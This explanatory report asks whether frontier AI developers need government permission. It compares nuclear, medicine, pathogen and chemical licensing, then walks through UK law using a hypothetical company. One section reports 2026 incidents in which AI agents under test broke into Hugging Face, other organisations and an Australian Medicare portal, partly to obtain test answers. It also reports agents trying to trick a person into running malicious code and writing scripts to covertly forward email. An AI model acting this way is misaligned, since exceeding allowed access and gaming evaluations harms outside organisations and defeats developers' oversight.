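# Do Companies Developing Frontier AI Need Government Permission? How the Law Regulates Potentially Dangerous AI

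## What counts as government permission, and what is frontier AI?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, at or near the limit of what current systems can do. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments require a licence before anyone runs a nuclear power station or sells a new medicine, and for several years researchers, legislators and some of the companies themselves have argued about whether training or releasing a frontier model should require one too. As of December 2026, most of the law that binds these companies is weaker than a licensing requirement. It makes them publish safety plans or notify an authority, or allows lawsuits after something has gone wrong. The argument intensified in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had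 broken into other organisations' computers.

### Which models count

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early and influential definition of frontier AI. The white paper's 24 listed authors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It defines frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models are models that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous abilities include letting a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

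In 2023 the authors did not think any model then in use had such abilities. They put "could" in the definition because they wanted the rules to apply before anyone knows whether a particular model is dangerous, since new abilities tend to appear without warning. The definition leaves out narrow systems. A drug-discovery program repurposed to find poisons may be very dangerous, but the authors would leave it to more targeted law.

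The paper acknowledges that its definition of frontier AI, which depends on whether a model "could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities", is too imprecise for regulatory use. Because a statute needs a measurable test, it suggests starting with models trained using a very large amount of computation. Legislators have mostly done the same. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, and several US state laws use 10^26.

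### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. The legal thresholds count a total, as an odometer does.)

For the kind of model that dominates the field, a standard estimate is

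C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model, also called its weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data, a token being a word or part of one. The 6 comes from counting. As the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, and that costs about twice as much again, another 4.

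Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data:

C = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This model lies just above a 10^25 threshold and well below a 10^26 one, so its developer can be covered by one law but not another. To reach 10^26 with the same data, the developer would need about 1.7 trillion parameters. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would finish the 1.2 × 10^25 run in about five weeks.

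The formula is a rule of thumb. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should count only those parameters. The formula also leaves out training that developers do after the main run, which a law may or may not count.

Compute appeals to legislators because a developer chooses the model's size (N) and the amount of training data (D) in advance, so a compute threshold can trigger a duty before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. But compute is only a proxy for danger. Better data and algorithms can produce a state-of-the-art model with less compute, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, and a threshold fixed in a statute does not change when that happens.

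### Where in a model's life a law could intervene

The white paper divides a model's life into development, deployment and what follows deployment. For questions of permission a finer division helps.

- **Building the data centre.** Training at this scale needs a large building full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. It is the most visible stage, and the one that reveals least about the model.
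- **Training.** The chips run for weeks or months, and what comes out is a file of weights. Whoever holds a copy of that file can run the model.
- **Internal use.** The developer uses its own model before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. This stage includes safety testing, and also putting the model to work on the company's own research.
- **Release.** The company makes the model available to outsiders, either as a hosted service or as weights to download. It can switch off a hosted service. It cannot call back weights that strangers have already copied.
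- **Export.** Weights, chips or access to a model cross a border. Governments controlled exports of sensitive technology long before AI, so this stage comes with a licensing system already in place.

Which stage matters most depends on the risk. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a shorter summary of the white paper written by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, identifies three difficulties. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, which is a reason for checks during training and before the model is used. Nobody can reliably control how a model behaves once it is in wide use, which is a reason for checks that continue after release. Models are also much easier to run than to create, so someone who steals the weights gets most of the benefit without having to train the model. A rule that applies only at release comes too late to address this risk of theft, because the weights are worth stealing as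 soon as training ends.

Internal use once looked like the least urgent stage to regulate, because a model that no customer could reach seemed unlikely to hurt anyone outside the company.

### The incidents of 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instruction) compromised its production systems, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. The company had been testing its models' hacking ability, with some of their usual refusals reduced, and the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

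The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of these runs, the earliest in April, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed nothing. In the worst case, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data and continued after recognising that the company was real. The newest of the three models involved stopped when it recognised this.

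Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. That seems fair, but the distinction would be little comfort to the organisations affected, and the company took about three months to find the earliest break-in.

The last case to come to light had happened earlier, in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days later. OpenAI says it found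 no evidence of access to patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and complained of the company's delay. His government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

Other reports followed the July disclosures. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models, had found agents from both companies taking unauthorised actions, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. On 18 November, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them.

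All three break-ins happened while the developers were testing or using models internally. A law that applied only after a company released a model would not have covered the prototype in the Hugging Face case.

### Seven forms of legal control

Regulation takes seven main forms, and only one of them is permission. A restaurant in England is subject to all seven. The table lists them roughly from strictest to loosest.

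| Form of control | What it means | In the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The activity is unlawful, and no official can allow it | Selling wine to a fifteen-year-old |
| Licence | The activity is unlawful until an authority says yes | Selling wine to anyone |
| Notification | The business must tell an authority, but does not need its consent | Registering the kitchen with the local council |
| Standing duty | A continuing requirement, with penalties for a breach | Keeping food at a safe temperature |
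| Stop power | An authority can halt an activity that needed no permission to begin | An inspector closing a kitchen full of rats |
| Liability after harm | Whoever causes harm may have to pay for it | A customer with food poisoning suing |
| Voluntary commitment | A promise that no law requires | Signing a trade body's pledge to cut salt |

A licence differs from a registration in that the applicant can't go ahead until the authority approves. If the authority never replies, a restaurant that has registered its kitchen can still open on the planned day, but one that has applied to sell wine can't sell it. People confuse the two requirements because both start with a form.

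The ranking is rough because it considers only how much the state decides in advance. An inspector who closes a kitchen harms the business more than any registration requirement does. Different types of regulation can also be combined. If a company must notify an authority 90 days before acting, and the authority can forbid the act during that time, the result is close to a licence, except that the company may proceed if the authority doesn't respond.

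Each of these forms exists in AI law, either in force or in draft. A bill introduced in the UK Parliament in September 2026 would ban the development of artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that can neutralise or get around the human authorities responsible for the country's security. Mondaq (2026) describes that bill and a proposed stop power, which would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems as a last resort. The stop power was proposed in House of Lords amendments, which the government has rejected. Notification and standing duties make up much of the EU's AI Act and of the American state laws.

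The 2023 white paper listed licensing as an option for the deployment of frontier models and "potentially" for their development. Its summary expressed uncertainty about whether licensing was warranted or feasible at the time. It also acknowledged that some of the paper's co-authors worked for companies that licensing would cover, and called readers' suspicion about this healthy. The suspicion is reasonable, since a licence can shut out competitors as well as protect the public.

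The first large test of liability began on 16 November 2026, when California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the state relies on consumer protection law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that harms the community at large. It wants money and court-ordered changes to the company's practices. Neither ground depends on a special law about AI, but a state can bring this kind of suit only after something has happened to sue over.

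An example of the loosest form is the agreement that the White House organised among the major AI companies, which KPBS describes as nonbinding. But public promises can still have legal consequences. A restaurant that advertises free-range eggs and serves other eggs may be misleading its customers. California's complaint includes a similar claim, that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are.

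### What the law does not forbid

In liberal legal systems, a person or company needs no permission for an activity unless a law requires it. Under Article 5 of the 1789 French Declaration of the Rights of Man, a classic statement of this principle, nobody may prevent what the law does not forbid. English and American law start from the same principle. Nobody had to authorise the first web browser or the first chatbot, and a company can begin training a larger model than any before it unless a statute prevents it.

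AI developers are still subject to other laws. Breaking into a computer can be a crime, a data centre usually needs planning permission, and data protection rules apply to an AI company as they do to a bank. But these laws apply to particular acts, and none of them sets a test for whether a model is safe enough to build.

Officials, by contrast, need a legal power before they can order anyone to do anything. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of state attorneys general called on OpenAI to cease the testing that had led to the breach "unless and until OpenAI can demonstrate" that it could be done safely, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The wording resembles a licence condition because it puts the burden of proof on the company, but it was a request that OpenAI was free to decline.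 Under a licensing law, the company would have had to make that demonstration before the tests began. Without one, a government that wants to stop the tests has to find a law the company has broken or pass a new one.

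## What permission do nuclear plants, medicines and dangerous pathogens need?

In Great Britain, anyone who wants to use a site to build or run a nuclear reactor needs a licence, which is the first of many permissions. A new medicine needs permission twice, once before researchers test it on people and again before anyone sells it. The rules for other dangerous things are often lighter, and the more dangerous thing doesn't always face the stricter rules. For example, a company needs a licence to sell a new cough medicine, while a laboratory that wants to keep plague bacteria has to notify the authorities and keep the bacteria secure.

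### Getting a nuclear site licence

Parliament first required licences for nuclear sites in the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959, which exempted the state's own Atomic Energy Authority. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 replaced it and is still the main law. It covers power stations, research reactors, and plants that make nuclear fuel or store it after use. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), an independent public body, has issued the licences since 2014 and charges applicants for its work.

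A licence goes to one company for one defined site, and the company can't transfer it. *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), ONR's guide for applicants, explains that the company must show it has a suitable site, staff who know enough to stay in charge of their contractors, and secure rights over the land. For a power station, those rights may have to last several hundred years. Before the decision, the applicant may spend time "shadow working", running its organisation as if it already held the licence while ONR reviews how well the arrangements work.

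The chief nuclear inspector decides whether to grant permission. If he refuses, he gives the company his reasons in writing, and it may fix the faults and apply again. The company has no statutory right of appeal, but it can ask a court to review the decision.

Sizewell C, a planned nuclear power station in Suffolk, shows how much of licensing concerns the company rather than the reactor. Its developer applied for a licence in June 2020. According to ONR (2024), the shareholders' agreement and the ownership of land at the site stopped ONR from granting one in 2022. ONR granted the licence in May 2024, after the company had resolved both issues. ONR expects a licensee to be the "controlling mind" on its site, and a company that its shareholders could overrule, or that did not control its own land, might not be able to keep its safety promises.

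Even then, Sizewell C could not start nuclear construction. ONR can grant a licence before the plant's safety argument is finished, and it prefers to grant one early because the licence gives it legal powers over everything that follows.

### The 36 conditions and the safety case

The 1965 Act obliges ONR to attach whatever conditions it thinks necessary or desirable for safety. In practice, nearly every licence has the same 36 conditions, on matters such as training, emergency plans, construction, experiments on existing plant, radioactive waste and the company's finances and staffing. ONR can change them at any time.

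Most of the conditions set a goal and leave the method to the licensee. Under condition 10, for example, the company designs its own training and ONR judges whether it is adequate. If ONR formally approves an arrangement, the company can't alter it without going back to ONR. Other conditions give ONR direct powers, such as condition 31, which lets it order the licensee to shut down a plant or process. *Nuclear site licence conditions*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (the nuclear regulator before ONR), explains that breaching any condition is a criminal offence.

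The licensee must also produce a safety case. The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the installation is safe at each stage of its life. A safety case sets out claims, the arguments for them and the evidence supporting those arguments. For example, a licensee might claim that a reactor vessel will not burst, and argue that the steel is tough enough to survive the largest crack that inspectors could have missed. The evidence would include toughness tests on the steel and a demonstration that the inspection method finds cracks of that size.

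The company writes the safety case and remains responsible for it. ONR's inspectors check a sample, concentrating on the greatest hazards. At the design stage, much of the case describes what the company intends to do, but by the time the plant operates, the company needs evidence for its claims. The draft also warns that producing a safety case does not by itself make an installation safe, since people have to carry it out.

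The legal test is whether the company has reduced risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 case about a coal mine, English courts have taken this to mean that an employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A nuclear operator therefore can't stop at an acceptable level of risk if a cheap improvement is available.

### How small a risk is small enough?

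ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), last revised in 2020, also sets numerical targets for accidents, with two figures for each kind of risk. A new plant should at least meet the Basic Safety Level. Once it meets the stricter Basic Safety Objective, inspectors need not normally press for more, although the company's legal duty continues.

| Risk from accidents at the site | Basic Safety Level | Basic Safety Objective |
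|---|---|---|
| Death of any one person off the site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| An accident that kills 100 people or more, at once or eventually | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

If a plant only just met the first level, someone who lived beside it for 60 years would face a total risk of about 60 × 1/10,000, or 0.6%. If it only just met the objective, the total would be about 0.006%.

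No one can measure risks this small by waiting for accidents. Engineers estimate them by listing the ways an accident could start and multiplying the chances that each layer of protection then fails. Suppose that a plant loses its connection to the electricity grid once in ten years, and that each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in a hundred. The plant would then lose all power with a frequency of

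0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If a flood that occurs once in 10,000 years would disable the grid connection and both generators, that flood alone makes a total loss of power ten times as likely as calculated. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded backup generators.

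The targets guide an inspector's judgement, so a company that meets them still has to defend the assumptions behind its numbers. ONR (2026) has proposed replacing the numerical targets with "risk indicators" and the objectives with "Regulatory Focus Levels". The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gave December 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

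### Hinkley Point C, one permission at a time

NNB GenCo is building two reactors at Hinkley Point C in Somerset for the French energy group EDF. ONR's predecessor licensed the site in November 2012. The chief nuclear inspector at the time pointed out, in The Independent's *EDF wins site licence to build first new nuclear power station*, that the company still needed environmental permits, planning consent and ONR's permission to start nuclear construction.

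Once licensed, the company still needs the regulator's agreement to pass certain stages, called hold points. According to ONR's *Hinkley Point C*, the regulator consented in March 2017 to the first concrete that mattered for nuclear safety, for a set of underground service tunnels. In November 2018 it let the company begin the concrete base under the first reactor. The next major step came in January 2022, when the regulator let the company start installing pipes, cables and machinery in bulk, according to ONR's *Permission granted for next construction phase at Hinkley Point C* (2022).

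One hold point came before the installation of the first reactor vessel in November 2024. The vessel is a steel container about 13 metres long that weighs nearly 500 tonnes and holds the reactor core. Nobody could show that the consequences of a failure would be tolerable, so the safety case has to show that the vessel won't fail. In July 2023 ONR told the company to obtain ONR's formal consent before moving the vessel into the reactor building.

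ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025) explains why ONR required formal consent for lifting the vessel. The lifting operation alone would probably not have justified it, but there had been quality shortfalls at the French factory that made the vessel, and irregularities in the records of a Japanese company that had made metal forgings for the nuclear industry. ONR also wanted an occasion to publish its reasons for trusting the vessel.

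Before ONR decided, the company had to satisfy three of its own bodies: a panel for the hold point, an internal regulator and a nuclear safety committee. The company had listed 20 unresolved points when the vessel left the factory. ONR consented with six still open because its specialists judged that they did not affect the installation and that the company could close them before hot testing the reactor. Even permission this detailed left ONR to judge which questions had to be answered first and which could wait.

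The second vessel took much less time. ONR's *Regulator streamline approvals process for Hinkley Point C Unit 2 reactor installation* (2026) says inspectors used a lighter form of permission, with a single readiness inspection, because the first installation had given them confidence.

ONR is under pressure to do more of this. In November 2025, a government taskforce called for a "radical reset" of nuclear regulation and made 47 recommendations. The government has accepted all of them in principle. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that the government expects to finish the reforms by the end of 2027 if Parliament has time for the legislation.

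Hinkley Point C was still under construction in October 2026, nearly 14 years after it got its licence. The regulator wasn't responsible for all of that time, because EDF didn't commit to building the plant until its final investment decision in July 2016, more than three and a half years after the licence was granted.

### Licensing in the United States

The United States initially controlled nuclear technology more strictly than a licensing system would. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the federal government owned the country's fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and the plants that produced it. A new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, controlled both. Private companies could not build their own power reactors. The Act also restricted information about atomic energy as soon as it existed, even if a private scientist had produced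 it.

Congress changed course with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let companies own and operate reactors under a licence, though they could not own the fuel until 1964. The Commission now both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics thought it was more enthusiastic about promotion. Congress abolished it in 1974, and a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in January 1975.

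In the United States, a company traditionally gets a construction permit for a nuclear plant based on a preliminary design and later applies for an operating licence. It therefore risks building a plant it can't use. This happened at Shoreham on Long Island, which cost more than $5 billion. State and local officials refused to take part in emergency planning because they did not believe the island could be evacuated. By the time the NRC granted a full-power licence in 1989, the owner had agreed to close the plant, and it never operated commercially.

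The NRC introduced a combined licence in 1989, partly to avoid a repeat. It covers both construction and operation, and lists in advance the tests that the finished plant must pass. The company that built two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia received combined licences in February 2012, but it could not load fuel into the first reactor until the NRC confirmed in August 2022 that the reactor met the criteria listed in its licence.

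An American licence to operate a nuclear plant lasts for up to 40 years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can renew it for 20 more at a time. A British licence has no end date, but its condition 15 requires periodic safety reviews. To speed up licensing, President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to rewrite its rules and decide applications for new reactors within 18 months.

### What the International Atomic Energy Agency can authorise

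The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs checks, called safeguards, that a country has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must accept these checks on all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them only voluntarily. A government declares what material it has and how its facilities work. Inspectors then compare the records with what they find, take samples, and install seals and cameras. They look above all for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. If they find discrepancies, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The IAEA also publishes safety standards, but it does not license power stations, and it can't forbid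 a government to build a reactor or order it to close one. National regulators such as ONR decide whether a plant may operate.

### Medicines: free to invent, restricted to test and sell

Until the 1960s, a British company could sell a new drug without proving to any official that it was safe. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around the world before its British distributor withdrew it in late 1961. Parliament responded with the Medicines Act 1968, and the current rules on selling medicines are in the Human Medicines Regulations 2012.

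A chemist needs no medicines licence to invent a drug and study it in a test tube, but tests on animals need licences from the Home Office. Tests on people need approval from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and a favourable opinion from an ethics committee. The sponsor submits laboratory and animal data, a trial plan, and information on how it makes the drug. Under amended regulations that took effect on 28 April 2026, a single application covers both reviews, and some lower-risk trials can use a quicker notification route, though the ethics committee still has to agree.

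Trials usually start with a few dozen volunteers and grow to hundreds or thousands of patients, so that an early mistake harms few people. Authorised trials can still cause serious harm. In March 2006 researchers at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave six healthy men an experimental antibody, TGN1412, in a trial that the MHRA had authorised. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had appeared safe in animals. All six suffered organ failure within hours but survived. The researchers had dosed them minutes apart, and an official inquiry later recommended longer gaps in trials of this kind.

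To sell the medicine, the company needs a second permission, called a marketing authorisation. The MHRA asks whether the company can make the product to a consistent quality, whether it works, and whether the benefits outweigh the risks. ONR does not face that last question in the same form, because the person who takes a medicine is usually the person who may benefit from it. The MHRA can suspend or withdraw an authorisation when new side effects appear.

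Ministers can allow the temporary supply of an unlicensed medicine during an outbreak. The MHRA, acting for them, authorised the Pfizer/BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine this way on 2 December 2020, and vaccination of the public began six days later.

### Modified organisms, pathogens and chemical weapons

For genetically modified organisms, the law controls the research itself. The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 apply in Great Britain to work with modified microbes in laboratories and other closed facilities. Before starting, the laboratory must assess the risk and put the work into one of four classes.

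- **Class 1** is work of no or negligible risk, such as adding a gene to a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria. The laboratory notifies HSE when it first uses its premises for genetic modification. Later class 1 projects need no new notification.
- **Class 2** is low risk. The laboratory notifies HSE of the work, and a site that is new to this class normally waits 45 days, during which the authorities can object.
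- **Classes 3 and 4** are medium and high risk, up to modified versions of the deadliest viruses. Work may not begin until HSE and the environment ministry consent in writing, which can take 90 days at a new site.

The scientists classify their own work. They need advice from a safety committee, and HSE can challenge their classification, but a laboratory that underestimates a risk may never apply for the consent it needs. Self-classification does, however, save officials from spending time on thousands of harmless experiments.

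Laboratories that keep dangerous natural pathogens have duties under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which Parliament passed after the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters in the United States. Schedule 5 of the Act lists pathogens and toxins that terrorists might want, including the Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and botulinum toxin. Whoever occupies the premises must notify the Home Secretary before keeping or using any of them, but need not wait for approval. The police can ask who has access and require better locks or alarms. The Home Secretary can deny a named person access or order the laboratory to get rid of the material.

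This law is about theft. Separate workplace rules cover infection, and they also rely mainly on notification for natural pathogens that infect people. Laboratories do need a licence to work with the pathogens that cause some animal diseases. The laboratories at Pirbright in Surrey had such licences in 2007, when foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the site, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms.

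The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 bans making or using chemical weapons, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. But some of the chemicals on Schedule 1, the strictest list under the Chemical Weapons Convention, have legitimate uses. Doctors have treated cancer with a nitrogen mustard, and food laboratories need small amounts of saxitoxin to test shellfish for it. Under the Act, a laboratory needs a government licence to make, keep or use a Schedule 1 chemical for a permitted purpose, even for research. The Convention also limits each country to one tonne of these chemicals in total, and international inspectors visit the facilities that governments declare.

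The table gives the British rules except where it names the United States. The penalties are maximums for the main offences.

| Technology | What triggers control | Does research itself need permission? | Who decides | Evidence required | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant | Using a site to install or operate a reactor or other listed installation | Yes for a research reactor; no for theory | ONR | A capable company and a suitable site, then a safety case at the hold points | Fine and prison |
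| Nuclear plant (US) | Building or operating a reactor | Yes for a research reactor; no for theory | NRC | Safety analysis, environmental review and emergency plans | Daily civil fines; prison for wilful breaches |
| Medicine, clinical trial | Testing the medicine on people | Yes for trials on people; laboratory work without animals needs no medicines licence | MHRA and an ethics committee | Laboratory and animal data, trial plan, manufacturing details | Fine and two years in prison |
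| Medicine, sale | Putting the medicine on the market | Not applicable | MHRA | Quality, effectiveness, and benefits that outweigh the risks | Fine and two years in prison |
| Genetically modified microbes | Contained work with them | Notification for lower-risk work; consent for classes 3 and 4 | HSE and the environment ministry | Risk assessment and containment measures | Fine and two years in prison |
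| Listed pathogens and toxins | Keeping or using them | No under the 2001 Act, but the laboratory must notify first | Nobody in advance; police and the Home Secretary can intervene | Details of security and of people with access, on request | Fine and five years in prison |
| Schedule 1 chemicals | Making, keeping or using them | Yes | The government's chemical weapons authority | A permitted purpose, with quantities and security arrangements | Fine for unlicensed permitted work; life in prison for a weapon |

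## What does UK law already require of a company that develops frontier AI?

As of December 2026, a company in the United Kingdom does not need permission to train a frontier AI model, use it internally or release it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The company would still need permission for several other things, such as its data centre, and would have to obey laws that Parliament wrote for businesses in general.

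Larkmoor is an imaginary London company that plans to build a data centre, train a frontier model there, use the model for its own research and then sell access to it as a chatbot. The UK has no real company quite like this. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. The country depends on American and Chinese models (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Where the rules differ within the UK, the example follows those of England.

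### Building the data centre

Larkmoor needs planning permission for its data centre under the Town and Country Planning Act 1990. It applies to the local council, which considers its own development plan, national policy and matters such as noise, traffic, water and the appearance of the building. The council does not consider what the computers will calculate, so it treats a data centre that trains a frontier model the same way as one that stores photographs if the buildings and their demands on the area are the same. If the council refuses permission, Larkmoor can appeal to the housing secretary.

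Until January 2026, councillors were the first to consider even the largest data centres, according to the law firm CMS. Regulations that took effect that month allow the developer of a nationally significant data centre to ask for ministers to decide on the project instead, according to WilmerHale's *Data Centers In The UK* (2026). In March, the housing ministry (MHCLG, 2026) published a direction that ministers will decide on a data centre campus at a landfill site in Buckinghamshire. The developer must still get consent to build.

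The government would like to approve most data centre projects. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026), open for consultation until 8 January 2027, proposes a "presumption of consent". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) explains that ministers would then rarely refuse a project over local harms that remain after the developer has tried to reduce them. Opponents can still go to court. WilmerHale warns developers that a judge may quash a permission if the project relied on voluntary environmental promises where the law required a formal assessment.

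Electricity may be harder to get than planning permission. If Larkmoor installs 50,000 chips, and each needs about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, the site will draw

50,000 × 1.5 kW = 75,000 kW, or 75 megawatts.

The queue for a grid connection of that size is long. The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) reports that in October Microsoft pulled out of a deal over a planned £2 billion data centre in Essex, reportedly after the local network operator warned that enough power might not be available until the early to mid-2030s. Larkmoor could build its own gas plant while it waits, but a plant of more than 50 megawatts needs national consent. The law firm Browne Jacobson complained that getting this consent separately from planning permission caused delays, and the January change was partly meant to let developers apply for both together.

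HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) offers "strategic" data centres help with the queue if they meet five tests, on energy costs, local communities, the environment, jobs and security. The security test includes strong cyber defences and sharing information with the government. None of the tests covers the safety of the AI models in the data centre, and operators that don't want the help don't have to meet them.

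### Selling shares and sending technology abroad

To pay for the building, Larkmoor sells 30% of its shares to an American fund. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, anyone whose stake in a company would rise above 25%, 50% or 75% must first get the government's clearance if the company works in one of 17 sensitive sectors, which include AI. The government has 30 working days to clear the deal or begin a fuller review, after which it can block the deal or attach conditions. If the fund buys the shares without clearance, the purchase is void and the fund commits an offence with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

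The 2021 regulations that define the AI sector cover companies whose AI identifies or tracks objects, people or events, or is used in advanced robotics or cyber security. Larkmoor's model is for general use, but it can recognise what is in a photograph and find flaws in software, so a cautious lawyer would tell the fund to notify. The government consulted in 2025 on revising the definitions.

The minister must decide whether this buyer's control of the company would endanger national security. If Larkmoor's founders kept all the shares, there would be no deal to clear, however dangerous their model was. The government can also intervene in deals over assets, including designs and software. In July 2022 it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. It could use the same power to examine a sale of Larkmoor's model weights, but not Larkmoor's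 decision to train the model.

Export licensing applies when goods or technology leave the country, including when someone emails a file abroad. The government publishes lists of items that need a licence, including some advanced chips and computers and some kinds of encryption. The lists do not name frontier AI models as a category, but they do include software "specially designed" to create or control programs that break into computers. That wording probably doesn't cover a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking, but no court has tested this. Larkmoor would also need a licence to export unlisted technology if it knew that the recipient meant to use it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

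Letting customers abroad use a hosted chatbot raises fewer export control questions than sending them a copy of the model, because the model's weights stay in the UK. When a customer in Paris uses a chatbot hosted in London, for example, only the answers are sent to France.

Larkmoor could avoid needing any of these three permissions by renting chips in an existing data centre, raising money without giving anyone more than a quarter of the company, and keeping its technology in Britain. It could then start training the largest model in the world without any official's approval.

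### Starting the training run

The UK has no compute threshold, so a training run that uses a hundred times the compute of the EU's threshold has the same legal status as one a student does for coursework. Larkmoor does not have to tell anyone that it has started training, and most of the law that applies at this stage concerns the training data.

Web pages contain a lot of information about real people, so Larkmoor must follow the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018. It registers with the regulator and pays a yearly fee. The Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner's Office as the regulator on 30 September 2026 (Stephenson Harwood, *Data And Cyber Update*, 2026). Larkmoor also needs a lawful reason for using the information. AI developers usually rely on "legitimate interests", which means they must weigh their own purpose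 against the effect on the people concerned.

If Larkmoor's use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, it must write an impact assessment before it starts using the data. If the assessment shows that the risk will stay high despite the company's planned safeguards, Larkmoor must also consult the Information Commission before it starts. The Commission has eight weeks to give written advice and can extend that deadline by six weeks. It can also prohibit the processing.

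This rule is the closest UK law comes to a check before training, but it is much weaker than a licence requirement. The company judges for itself whether the remaining risk is high, and if it decides the risk is not high, it does not have to consult the regulator. The rule also covers only risks to the people whose data is used. A model trained only on chemistry papers with the names removed could be far more dangerous to the public than one trained on personal data, yet raise no data protection issue.

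In June 2024, Meta paused its plans to train AI on the public posts of British Facebook and Instagram users after the regulator asked it to. Meta then made it easier for users to object, and in September it announced that it would go ahead. The regulator responded that it had not approved the training and that Meta was responsible for showing that it complied with the law.

Copyright is the other main constraint. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, Larkmoor infringes copyright if it copies protected books or photographs in the UK without permission, unless an exception applies. The exception for computer analysis of texts covers only non-commercial research. Larkmoor may therefore need thousands of permissions to train its AI, but these come from authors, publishers and photographers, not the government, and they can refuse for any reason or charge for permission.

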